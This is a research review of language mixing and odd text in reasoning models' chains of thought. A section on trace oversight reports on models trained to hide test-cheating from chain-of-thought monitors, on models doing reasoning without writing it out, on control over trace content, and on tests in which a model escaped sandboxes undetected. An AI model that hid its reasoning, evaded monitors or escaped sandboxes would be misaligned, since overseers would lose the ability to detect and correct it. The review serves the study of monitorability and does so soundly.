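DeepSeek continued to use a language-consistency reward in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), along with a length penalty. The French company Mistral also trained its reasoning model to keep to the user's language. On versions of the 2024 AIME in French, Spanish, German, Italian, Russian and Chinese, the model scored 4.3% to 9.9% lower than in English, a difference of one to three questions on the actual test. *Magistral* (2025) suggests the language constraint as a possible cause, but also notes that the base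 model had roughly the same gap, so most of the difference may have existed before Mistral applied any rewards.

Researchers have since weighted language against accuracy in quite different ways. *Think Natively* (2025) tests a version of Mistral's reward that gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. *R3S* (2026) is stricter and gives a correct answer 1 only if the reasoning and the answer are in the target language, the format is right and the text doesn't repeat itself. The table shows the reward under each design when all conditions other than the answer and the language are met. It leaves out DeepSeek's format reward, which is the same in all three cases.

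| Reward design | Right answer, right language | Right answer, wrong language | Wrong answer, right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral's reward as tested in *Think Natively* | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| *R3S* | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Under the *R3S* design, a correct answer with reasoning in the wrong language earns less than a wrong answer with tidy reasoning. A model would therefore stop using a helpful language even if its accuracy fell sharply. With the Mistral-style reward, it would do so only if accuracy fell by less than about 11 percentage points, because the 0.1 reward for language is one-ninth of the 0.9 reward for a correct answer.

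DeepSeek's reward is also the only one of the three that distinguishes a trace with one foreign word from one with hundreds. The others make a yes-or-no decision about the language, so a model can pass while still mixing languages. *Think Natively* reports that its own method, which adds a reward for reasoning that resembles good English reasoning, almost overcomes the trade-off between consistency and accuracy. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined a model trained with that method and found that its reasoning, supposedly in the target language, often contained Chinese and English words. In one example, the lines begin in Thai and then continue in a mix of English and formulas. The model had apparently learned to include just enough of the target language to satisfy the detector while still using the languages it reasoned best in.

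Some rewards also penalize repetition. *ReasonXL* (2026) gives a weight of 0.2 to language and 0.3 to a repetition penalty in training runs for German, Italian, Spanish and French. Its language score counts the trace for 60% and the rest of the output for 40%. The repetition penalty applies to loops of one to five tokens, to any token that makes up more than 15% of the text, and to runs of four or more identical characters. It would catch a trace stuck on "illusions illusions illusions" but miss "watchers" or an occasional odd "vantage", which are neither repeated in sequence nor anywhere near 15% of the text. None of these rewards measures whether a word still has its usual meaning.

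### Does rewarding readability make traces less faithful?

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Critics of readability rewards worry that a model could learn to satisfy the reward without reasoning in the way its trace describes. Suppose a model reasons best in a mixture of English and Chinese. After training with a language reward, it might do the same reasoning in English, or it might do more of the reasoning internally and write a neat English account that contributes little to the answer. If both approaches are equally accurate, they earn the same reward. DeepSeek measured only language and accuracy in its ablation, so the results can't show which approach the model learned.

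DeepSeek's developers had a related concern. Guo and colleagues concede that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential that human ways of reasoning would limit.

There is good evidence that rewards penalizing particular thoughts can produce misleading traces. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model both to write programs that passed visible tests and to evade a monitor that read its traces. They then picked a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its reasoning. The monitor caught only 1.4% of that version's cheating solutions.

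A language reward applies much milder pressure. A trace containing "I will hard-code the expected output" in English gets the same reward as an honest plan in English, so the reward doesn't push the model to hide the plan. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward is more worrying because it scores the trace along with the answer, so a model can improve its score by leaving a harmful thought unwritten. Fine-tuning on selected traces has a similar weakness if the people or programs selecting them reject certain kinds of content.

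Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Anwar and colleagues point out that outcome-only training shapes a trace to help produce a high-scoring output, while a monitor wants to use it for something else, such as predicting whether the output is harmful. Training has no reason to preserve details that only the monitor needs. They propose to reward traces directly for being informative about the output. For each prompt, the model writes $n$ pairs of a trace and an output. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives output $i$ after trace $k$, and $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens, pair $i$ earns

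$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\text{mean}(p_{i1}, p_{i2}, \ldots, p_{in})}$$

The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the group's traces on average. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 on average across the group. The logarithm of the ratio is then $\log 4$, or about 1.39, before dividing by length. If the trace is filler that could have come before any of the outputs, the logarithm is close to zero.

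By itself, this reward would also favor a private code, because it uses the model's own probabilities to judge what a trace conveys. A model could use "marinade" to mean "subtract" and score well, even though no one else could follow the trace. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the outputs that follow a given trace change, which discourages the model from giving old words new meanings. The penalty preserves whatever meanings the words had at the start of this training, so it would not undo earlier drift.

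When they applied the method to the model that hid its cheating, the monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but had a false alarm rate of 20.1%. Rewarding longer traces alone raised detection only to 3.9%, so most of the improvement came from what the traces contained. Even with the full method, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating.

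The same researchers found that a length penalty, which DeepSeek-V3.2 combines with its language reward, can reduce readability. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, and had another model rate the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning they contained). On GPQA Diamond, the average overall score, the geometric mean of the two ratings, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. Training with the informativeness reward then recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On the AIME, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

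These results suggest judging a readability reward by what it measures. A reward based on counting English words gives a model little incentive to hide anything, though it doesn't make the trace more complete. A reward for having no suspicious content is much more likely to produce traces that mislead readers.

### Where oversight through traces stands

Developers now commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions, its trace or both. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reviewed how well this works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than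 they expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write out difficult reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model tested. A language reward doesn't help here because it can only affect reasoning that the model writes down.

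A month earlier, OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without a trace when their base models predict text more accurately, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. In a December LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with text prediction and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond monitoring traces.

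If this trend continues, it could also affect the quirks. A model that can do more of a problem internally depends less on the exact words of its trace. More of those words would then have no effect on the answer, and outcome-only training would do less to keep them in order. Neither OpenAI's study nor the institute's tested this prediction, which comes from the policy-gradient argument.

Another concern is whether models can deliberately control what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that they were poor at this and treated it as reassuring, because a model that can't control its trace can't easily use it to fool a monitor. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. The institute's tests also found that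 recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

The institute also tested how much a monitor can catch when it sees only a model's actions and not the trace. It told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running programs. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

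## Tests that remove or force the odd text in trained models

A language reward changes the model, so a loss of accuracy could come from the extra training or from the missing languages. Researchers can also leave the trained model unchanged and intervene only while it writes, by blocking one language, forcing another or supplying a reasoning trace in advance. If accuracy falls when the odd text is removed, the text may have been helping the model reach correct answers.

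### Blocking English in QwQ-32B-Preview

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* includes a test of this kind on QwQ-32B-Preview, which used some English in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems. The researchers blocked the English with a mask. At each step, a model gives every token $t$ a probability $p(t)$. The mask sets the probability of all tokens outside an allowed set $A$ to zero and scales up the rest:

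$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in A$$

Suppose QwQ is writing a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero and gives the English word "undefined" a probability of 0.6, 无意义 ("meaningless") 0.3 and 未定义 ("not yet defined") 0.1. With English blocked, the two Chinese options rise to 0.75 and 0.25. QwQ always took the most probable token in this experiment, so it would write 无意义. Formulas contain Latin letters in any language, so the program treated text inside brackets as mathematics.

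Restricting QwQ to Chinese lowered its accuracy on the Chinese MATH-500 problems by 5.6 percentage points, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the restriction had no effect (p = 0.0017). If the test was two-sided, that p-value implies that about 80 answers changed, roughly 54 from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right.

On Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same mask raised accuracy.

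| Test | Chinese prompts, no mask | English prompts, no mask | Effect of allowing only Chinese on Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 5.6 points lower |
| Gaokao Cloze | 87.7% | 84.3% | Higher |

The researchers attribute the difference to the model's strengths in each language. QwQ did better in Chinese on Gaokao questions, which probably appear mostly in Chinese in the training data, and slightly better in English on MATH-500. Blocking English therefore took away its stronger language only on MATH-500.

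If this is right, the benefit on MATH-500 may come from access to English rather than from mixing itself. QwQ did no better on the Chinese problems, where it mixed languages freely, than on the English ones, where it reasoned almost entirely in English. The experiment couldn't test whether mixing in Chinese helps on English problems, because QwQ used Chinese in only three of its answers to them (0.6%).

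The mask also blocked some English that has little to do with mathematics. QwQ often writes "Final Answer" in English at the end of a Chinese solution, and a model that can't write its usual closing line might do worse for that reason alone. The researchers acknowledge that a hard constraint may itself reduce performance.

### A probe that chooses when to switch

If some language switches help and others hurt, a program that can tell them apart should do better than either free mixing or a complete ban. The same researchers trained such a program for QwQ, using a probe, which is a small network that reads a larger model's internal activations. The probe's inputs were activations from five of QwQ's layers, the direction of the possible switch, whether QwQ was about to switch unprompted, and how evenly QwQ's probability was divided between Chinese and English.

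The researchers labeled each switch by comparing a full solution that contained it with one in which they had prevented it at that single token. They called the switch beneficial if only the solution with it was correct, harmful if only the solution without it was correct, and neutral if both were correct or both were wrong. They also forced some switches that QwQ hadn't made, at points where either language was a plausible continuation for the model, and labeled those the same way. In training, they adjusted the labels for length, treating a switch as more likely to be beneficial if the solution without it was much longer.

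Of the 2,670 labeled switches on Gaokao Cloze, 382 were beneficial, 268 were harmful, and the other 2,020, about three-quarters, were neutral, meaning they had no effect on whether the answer was right. Even the beneficial and harmful effects may have had little to do with language, because changing any token early in a long solution can change the reasoning that follows. Replacing the token with a synonym in the same language would show how often that happens.

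While QwQ worked, the probe blocked switches it predicted would be harmful and forced ones it predicted would be helpful. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH-500 and by 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12 points across five random divisions of the data. Each division held out a fifth of the problems for testing, about 100 for MATH-500 and 24 for Gaokao Cloze, so the average gains were fewer than two problems and fewer than one. A probe trained on Gaokao Cloze also raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 3.33 points, or one problem, while a probe trained on MATH-500 did not raise it.

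The researchers also scored the probe's decisions, with +1 for an intervention that their labels supported, −1 for one that the labels opposed and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.0056 on MATH-500, about twice its standard deviation. On Gaokao Cloze it was 0.00014 with a standard deviation of 0.0040, which is indistinguishable from zero. It is therefore hard to attribute the Gaokao Cloze gain, the larger of the two, to good decisions about switches.

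Two-thirds of the probe's interventions on Gaokao Cloze promoted English, although banning English there had helped. In one case the probe replaced the Chinese name of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality with the English one. Short English technical terms may help while longer English passages hurt, but the Gaokao results are too noisy to establish this.

### Forcing a script

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that banned "wait", masked tokens by script rather than by language in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*. Their Latin setting allows any language written in the Latin alphabet, such as English or French, and their Han setting allows Chinese characters. They tested three distilled versions of R1 on questions in six languages.

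Forcing the models to reason in Latin script raised their accuracy on Hindi questions but lowered it on Chinese ones. Their accuracy on English and French questions fell when they had to reason in Han characters.

The effect of a mask depends on which language it removes. This explains most of the results, even though these look inconsistent with the QwQ experiment, where a mask hurt performance on one test and improved it on another.

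| Model and questions | What the mask allowed | What the model lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, Chinese MATH-500 | Chinese | English, probably its stronger language here | Lower |
| QwQ, Chinese Gaokao Cloze | Chinese | English, probably its weaker language here | Higher |
| R1 distilled models, Hindi | Latin script | Hindi's own script, in which they had little practice | Higher |
| R1 distilled models, English and French | Han script | The script of the question and of most of their practice | Lower |
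| R1 distilled models, Chinese | Latin script | Chinese, in which they had ample practice | Lower |

Every result in the table also includes any harm the constraint itself does to accuracy. A mask that moves a model into a better language can raise accuracy despite that harm, as it did for Hindi, so the better language's true advantage may be larger than the measured gain. When accuracy falls, the constraint and the loss of the missing language may both contribute, and the result doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each. This problem affects the QwQ result on MATH-500 but not the gain on Gaokao Cloze, which is therefore clearer evidence, although it comes from far fewer questions.

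Wang, Lange and colleagues also looked for the source of the mixing inside the models, using a technique called the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is turned into a prediction. The logit lens applies the model's final prediction step to the activations of earlier layers, which gives a rough prediction of the next token at each layer. The mixture of scripts in these earlier predictions closely matched the mixture in the written traces.

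They take this to mean that language mixing reflects the model's internal preferences. A model that represents part of a problem in Latin-script tokens would then tend to write that part in Latin script too. But the match doesn't show whether the preference is useful, since a model could also have an internal preference for a bad habit. Agreement much earlier in the network is more informative than agreement in the last few layers, which is expected because those layers are about to produce the written token.

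### Steering with a prefix

A gentler way to force a language is to write the first words of the trace in that language and let the model continue. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking the model to think in the language of the question. The German prefix, for example, means "By request, I will begin to think in German." The study tested eight open models on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions in 15 languages.

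The models mostly followed the prefix rather than the request. The table shows accuracy for two of the models, with the share of the trace in the question's language in brackets.

| Language of the question | Qwen3-14B, request | Qwen3-14B, prefix | R1-Distill-Llama-70B, request | R1-Distill-Llama-70B, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% (96%) | 71% (96%) | 84% (95%) | 86% (95%) |
| Spanish | 75% (1%) | 68% (96%) | 68% (9%) | 79% (78%) |
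| Hindi | 70% (0%) | 54% (76%) | 65% (4%) | 75% (73%) |
| Swahili | 48% (2%) | 24% (96%) | 63% (6%) | 62% (90%) |
| Yoruba | 42% (7%) | 20% (91%) | 40% (9%) | 36% (94%) |

The English row works as a control. Qwen3-14B reasoned in English 96% of the time under both methods, yet it lost six points with the prefix. Changing the method evidently lowers this model's score by itself, and may explain almost all of its seven-point loss in Spanish. Its losses in Swahili and Yoruba, at more than 20 points each, are far too large for the change of method alone to explain.

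Zhao and colleagues conclude that forcing the language often lowers accuracy, and it did for most of their models in Yoruba. But the Llama model gained 11 points in Spanish and 10 in Hindi when it was forced to use those languages. So a model's default language is not always its best one, even in models trained to reason well by reinforcement learning or distillation. The Hindi result also conflicts with the script experiment, in which distilled models did better when they switched away from Hindi's script. The two experiments used different models, questions and methods of control, so neither settles how well such models reason in Hindi.

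### Comparing traces without interfering

Researchers can avoid the side effects of a constraint by comparing traces that the model wrote freely. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected traces from 17 models with prompts in 23 languages and measured language mixing in several ways. They then estimated how each measure related to correct answers, adjusting for each model's overall ability, the question's difficulty and how much training text exists in the language.

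How often a trace switched languages had no significant relationship to accuracy. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged whether the words after a switch had the right meaning. Traces with more accurate switches were more often correct, while the fluency of the switches made no significant difference. But in a larger set of more than 80,000 traces, including some from models that Lin and Jurgens had fine-tuned, frequent switching was associated with wrong answers, and reasoning mainly in English with right ones.

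Traces with bursty switching were also less accurate. Burstiness compares the average length $\mu$ of the stretches in one language with their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$B = \frac{\sigma - \mu}{\sigma + \mu}$$

A trace that switches after exactly every ten words has $\sigma = 0$ and scores −1. If a model switched with the same probability after every word, $\sigma$ and $\mu$ would be about equal and the score would be close to zero. High scores mean that switches come in clusters separated by long stretches in one language. Lin and Jurgens interpret the result as a sign that random switching is unhelpful, but a more natural reading is that clusters of switches are associated with wrong answers.

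Those clusters may appear because the reasoning has already gone wrong. QwQ sometimes changes language completely when it gets stuck or finds an error, and often fails to solve the problem afterwards. Adjusting for question difficulty doesn't remove this confound, because a trace can go wrong on an easy question too.

*x1* (2026), which trains models to choose a language of reasoning, found a slight association in the other direction. The researchers compared the trained model with its starting model on samples where mixing had increased or decreased. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the net benefit was 0.85% where mixing had increased and 0.11% where it had decreased. On an easier set, the figures were 0.26% and 0.21%. Differences this small are consistent with mixing having no effect.

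### Repetition and unreadable passages

The evidence on garbled text is thinner, except for plain repetition. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that detects when a reasoning model has fallen into a loop. A simple classifier recognizes the loop as it happens from the model's activations at the blank line after each chunk of reasoning. The tool then cuts the trace and prompts the model to continue. Traces became much shorter with minimal loss of quality, which is good evidence that this repetition contributes little to the answer. The result may not apply to an odd word that appears once in an otherwise sensible sentence.

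A difference between two companies hosting R1 provided an accidental test of unreadable text. The researcher Jozdien had reported that R1 often produced illegible traces on graduate-level science questions. The blogger nostalgebraist suspected a faulty installation and, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran the same questions through another company's copy of R1, which wrote readable traces. On the questions where the first copy's traces had been least legible, that copy answered incorrectly 78% of the time and the second copy 48%.

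The unreadable text gave the first copy no advantage over readable reasoning, but it may not have caused the errors, since a faulty installation could damage both the text and the answers. Jozdien accepted the criticism but replied that illegible reasoning could still be better than no reasoning, even if it is worse than readable reasoning. Testing that would require stopping the trace where it becomes illegible and making the model answer immediately. nostalgebraist suspects that the garbled text would not help in this comparison either, but did not run the test.

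L. Bernick gave QwQ complete reasoning traces that it had to treat as its own, sampled several answers after each one, and compared their accuracy with the model's usual accuracy on the same question. Traces that GPT-4o had graded as less legible raised accuracy more, but this effect disappeared when Bernick controlled for trace length.

The simplest explanation is that longer traces contain more useful reasoning and are also graded as less legible. But some researchers have suggested that odd words help by giving the model more room to compute. If so, controlling for length would hide their benefit, because it would come from the added length. Comparing odd words with the same number of ordinary filler words would distinguish these explanations.

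The grades are another weakness. Bernick found that graders disagreed and that some may have marked traces down for Chinese that made sense in context. Bernick's post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes how hard it is to reproduce and measure unreadable text in open models. As in other experiments with supplied traces, the model may also copy an answer stated at the end of a trace without using the reasoning before it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests for this with 500 traces whose steps are correct but whose last line gives a wrong answer. Bernick's result would be more informative if the traces had stopped before their conclusions.

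### o3 and its own pet words

Outsiders can't run a masking test on o3, because OpenAI doesn't let users change the probabilities of individual tokens in its reasoning models. One forum user tried an indirect test by asking o3 for a new sudoku puzzle and adding strings of words that o3 overuses, such as "marinade disclaim illusions", to the request. o3 designed the puzzle without mentioning them. When the user replaced them with random words such as "glitch quantum glitch syntax", o3's reasoning included a remark about the odd phrase.

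The user guessed that the pet words act as padding that slightly shifts the model's internal state but has no meaning of its own. A second user repeated the test and got a much weaker contrast. o3's only reference to the random words was a wish for "a more glitchy feel", a reasonable response to a request containing the word "glitch". Near-synonyms of the pet words, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions", produced one brief, inaccurate comment.

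Both users tried only a few prompts and saw summaries of o3's reasoning instead of the full trace, so o3 could have discussed the pet words without either of them knowing. Models also learn to ignore stray text, since web pages are full of it. Even a clear result would show only how o3 reads these words in a user's request, and o3 might treat them differently in its own reasoning. The first user also grew doubtful later because, in one set of transcripts, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" were in exactly the same phrase, which is odd for interchangeable padding.

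### From a finished model back to its training

An unfamiliar intervention can make useless text look useful, but it can also make influential text look useless if the model ignores the edit. *Thought Branches* (2025) demonstrated the second problem in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or blow the whistle. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from another context had almost no effect on what the model did. The effects were larger and more consistent in direction when the researchers resampled the trace until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

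The same approach could improve the language tests. Instead of masking English, researchers could sample many continuations from the point just before a switch and compare those that stay in Chinese with those that switch. Both groups would then contain only text that the model plausibly writes, although the comparison would need many samples wherever the model nearly always switches.

Better interventions would still measure only a trait's effect at the end of training, but its spread depended on the reward gap at the time. QwQ could have started using English terms by accident, then had so little practice finishing problems in Chinese that it came to need them. Masking those terms would then reduce its accuracy, even though it first used them by accident. A habit that the finished model can do without, such as "wait", may also have been useful earlier in training.

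Masking English at successive checkpoints would help separate these histories. If English was useful from the beginning, masking it should reduce accuracy in early checkpoints, before the model has come to depend on it. If the loss appears only after English has become common, dependence is the better explanation. Retraining the model briefly under the mask would then show how much of the loss occurs only because the model is not used to reasoning without English. The Tina experiment compared checkpoints without a mask, and the QwQ experiment used a mask on a single finished model.

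## How often the odd text appears in released models

Estimates of how often mixed languages and unreadable text appear differ widely, because researchers have counted different things and one prominent estimate came from a copy of R1 that probably wasn't running properly. Masking a language can show whether it helps a model, but doesn't measure how often the model normally uses it.

### Switches between Chinese and English

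*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* gives the fullest count of switches between Chinese and English, comparing ten models on the MATH-500 problems in both languages. A program deletes formulas, digits and symbols from each response, then looks for runs of Chinese characters or Latin letters. It ignores single letters, function names such as "sin" and geometric labels such as "ABCD". It records a switch whenever a run in one script follows a run in the other.

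The table shows eight of the models. Its third, fourth and fifth columns are for the Chinese problems.

| Model | Last main stage of training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese | English problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% | 0.0% |
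| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| R1 | Rewards for correct answers and language | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% | 0.0% |

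Models almost never used Chinese words when working on English problems, except for DeepSeek-V3-Base. Writing habits probably explain part of this asymmetry, since Chinese technical prose often includes English terms and English prose rarely includes Chinese ones.

The researchers attribute the differences between the models to their stages of training. Pretrained models mix languages to some extent because some web text does. Fine-tuning on single-language responses and rewards based on human preferences then suppress the mixing. It returns when models are rewarded for correct answers, because those rewards don't restrict the language of the reasoning.

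The Qwen models fit this account well. The instruct version switched languages in 8.8% of its responses, and QwQ-32B-Preview did so in 77.4%. Longer responses have more chances to contain a switch, and the preview's Chinese responses averaged 1,580 tokens, compared with 672 for the instruct model. But if the instruct model had kept switching at the same rate for 1,580 tokens, only about a fifth of its responses would have contained a switch.

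The share of problems with a switch is still a crude measure, because it counts a Chinese solution that ends with the words "Final Answer" as mixed, the same as one that is half in English. QwQ-32B-Preview's habit of ending with "Final Answer" must account for some of the 77.4%, but it doesn't explain an average of more than seven switches per problem.

The DeepSeek models fit the account less well. R1-Zero is the only model in the table that went straight from pretraining to rewards for correct answers, so it should show the effect of those rewards most clearly. It mixed languages in 10.9% of problems, hardly more than DeepSeek-V3 and far less than its own base model. The researchers disregard the base model's figure because that model tended to ramble off topic and fail to stop.

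### Did R1-Zero mix languages less than R1?

R1 switched languages on more than twice the share of problems that R1-Zero did, even though DeepSeek had added a language reward because R1-Zero mixed languages. R1's responses were about 30% longer, but adjusting for length would raise R1-Zero's figure only to about 14%.

The researchers suggest that the discrepancy may come from their use of greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most probable next token. People normally run reasoning models with some randomness. Suppose a Chinese trace has 100 places where an English word has a 1% chance of coming next. Random sampling would produce at least one English word in 63% of such traces, but greedy decoding would never produce any. If R1-Zero's mixing consisted mostly of such unlikely words, this test would have missed it.

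Greedy decoding could also have inflated R1's count. DeepSeek warns that greedy decoding makes long reasoning outputs more repetitive, and a loop that contains an English phrase adds two switches each time it repeats. Rerunning the test at DeepSeek's recommended settings would show how much of the difference remains.

However, another column of the same table is consistent with DeepSeek's account. Tokens in a language other than Chinese made up 0.82% of R1-Zero's output and 0.38% of R1's. Dividing the average number of switches by the share of problems with a switch gives about two switches per mixed response for R1-Zero and about 16 for R1. R1-Zero seldom left Chinese, but when it did, it typically stayed in English for a while before switching back. R1 more often inserted short English expressions into Chinese sentences.

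One might expect R1's pattern from a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, because such a reward penalizes a long English passage heavily but barely penalizes an isolated English term. A trace with 0.38% of its words in English would still receive 0.996 out of 1. The finished QwQ-32B has a similar pattern, with about 21 switches per mixed response but only 0.48% of its tokens outside Chinese. This similarity is weak evidence for the researchers' suspicion that the Qwen team added some constraint on language after the preview.

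### Harder questions bring more mixing

Wang, Lange and colleagues, whose script masks raised accuracy in some languages and lowered it in others, also measured how much models mix languages without the masks. They used general-knowledge questions in 15 languages and logic puzzles in six. In the puzzles, the model has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie, which gets harder with more characters. Unlike the study of Chinese and English, this one ran each model at its official settings.

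They split every trace into lines and had a language-identification program label each line. They then measured mixing by the entropy of the languages' shares $p_k$:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy is zero if every line is in the same language. With natural logarithms, it is 0.33 for a 90/10 split between two languages and 1.03 for a 50/30/20 split among three.

Entropy mostly rose with the number of characters in the puzzle, and it also rose with the level of the subject. For the distilled R1 model with 70 billion parameters, it was 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 in high school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, it rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

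The models mostly reasoned in the language of the question when it was English or Chinese. When the question was in Arabic, the 70-billion-parameter model mixed Arabic with English, Persian and Chinese. The final answers stayed much closer to the language of the question. Wang, Lange and colleagues find this unsurprising, because training generally rewards or supervises the answer and leaves the reasoning unconstrained. Fine-tuning probably matters more here than the accuracy reward, because that reward doesn't depend on the language of the answer either.

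QwQ-32B-Preview also mixed languages more on harder problems. These problems led to longer responses, which had slightly more switches per token and a larger share of English. The researchers interpret the mixing as a strategy for difficult problems, but the correlation doesn't establish that it is useful. The model may have learned the vocabulary of advanced mathematics better in English, or it may switch languages more when its reasoning becomes confused.

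Subject matter seems to have its own effect on language mixing. The models mixed languages more often in science and mathematics than in the humanities and social sciences, even though their accuracy suggested no clear difference in difficulty. Technical terms could explain this, as could measurement error, because lines full of formulas contain few words from which a program can identify the language.

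The entropy measure also handles language switches within a sentence poorly, although these were the most common kind in QwQ-32B-Preview. The program labels a line "unknown" when its confidence is below 50%, which usually happens when the line contains several languages or mostly symbols. In addition, the researchers appear to average each language's share over all traces before computing the entropy. If so, a model that reasoned entirely in French on half the questions and entirely in English on the other half would score 0.69, the same as one that alternated between the two languages at every line.

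Imitation alone can increase mixing by this measure, since it rose in distilled models that had no reinforcement learning of their own. On the puzzles, distillation from R1 raised average entropy from 0.07 to 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.17 to 0.26 for Qwen2.5-32B. The increase came mostly from questions in languages other than English and Chinese. On Chinese questions, the Qwen model's entropy fell from 0.26 to 0.09. Wang, Lange and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's examples were mostly in English and Chinese, which would lead the models to default to those two languages whatever the question was written in.

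### R1's unreadable traces and a change of host

Jozdien's report of illegible traces from R1 became standard evidence in debates about strange reasoning, but the result did not replicate when nostalgebraist used a different host for the model in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Both studies gave R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond without the answer choices, collected three traces per question, and had GPT-4o score their illegibility.

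| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score (higher is worse) | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the second host scored above 5. Among the 60 worst traces from the original host, 42 had ended in wrong answers.

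nostalgebraist had grounds for suspicion before running the test. In their experience, R1 writes long but fluent traces on these questions, while o3 starts oddly and soon descends into its pet words. The garbled R1 traces resembled neither. They looked like tokens picked almost at random from the whole vocabulary, with fragments such as "takeoffwhetherdenumg". nostalgebraist had also seen badly configured copies of R1 produce such text in their final answers. A quirk that survives because the reward ignores the trace should mostly stay in the trace, so garbled answers point to a fault in how the host ran the model.

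One possible fault is quantization, storing a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. Jozdien remembered that the hosts with readable traces were the ones that advertised quantized copies, which could have meant that the unreadable text came from the more faithful copies. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts in the comparison used the same 8-bit format. The second host's copy was more accurate, which is better evidence that the first was the faulty one. Nobody has identified the fault.

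Jozdien found the re-run "pretty convincing" and conceded that faulty hosting had contaminated the results, so some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. Jozdien wrote that it would have been better to compare the hosts' accuracy first than to rely on their labels. A third host, which nostalgebraist tried and then dropped, often returned empty answers, apparently because the model ran out of room while reasoning. Anyone who studies odd text through a hosting company needs to check the host for faults like these.

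The check would also be useful for the count of switches between Chinese and English. All the DeepSeek models in that count were run through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts and which Jozdien and nostalgebraist also used. A faulty host could have affected the figures for R1 or R1-Zero, although greedy decoding makes random-looking text less likely.

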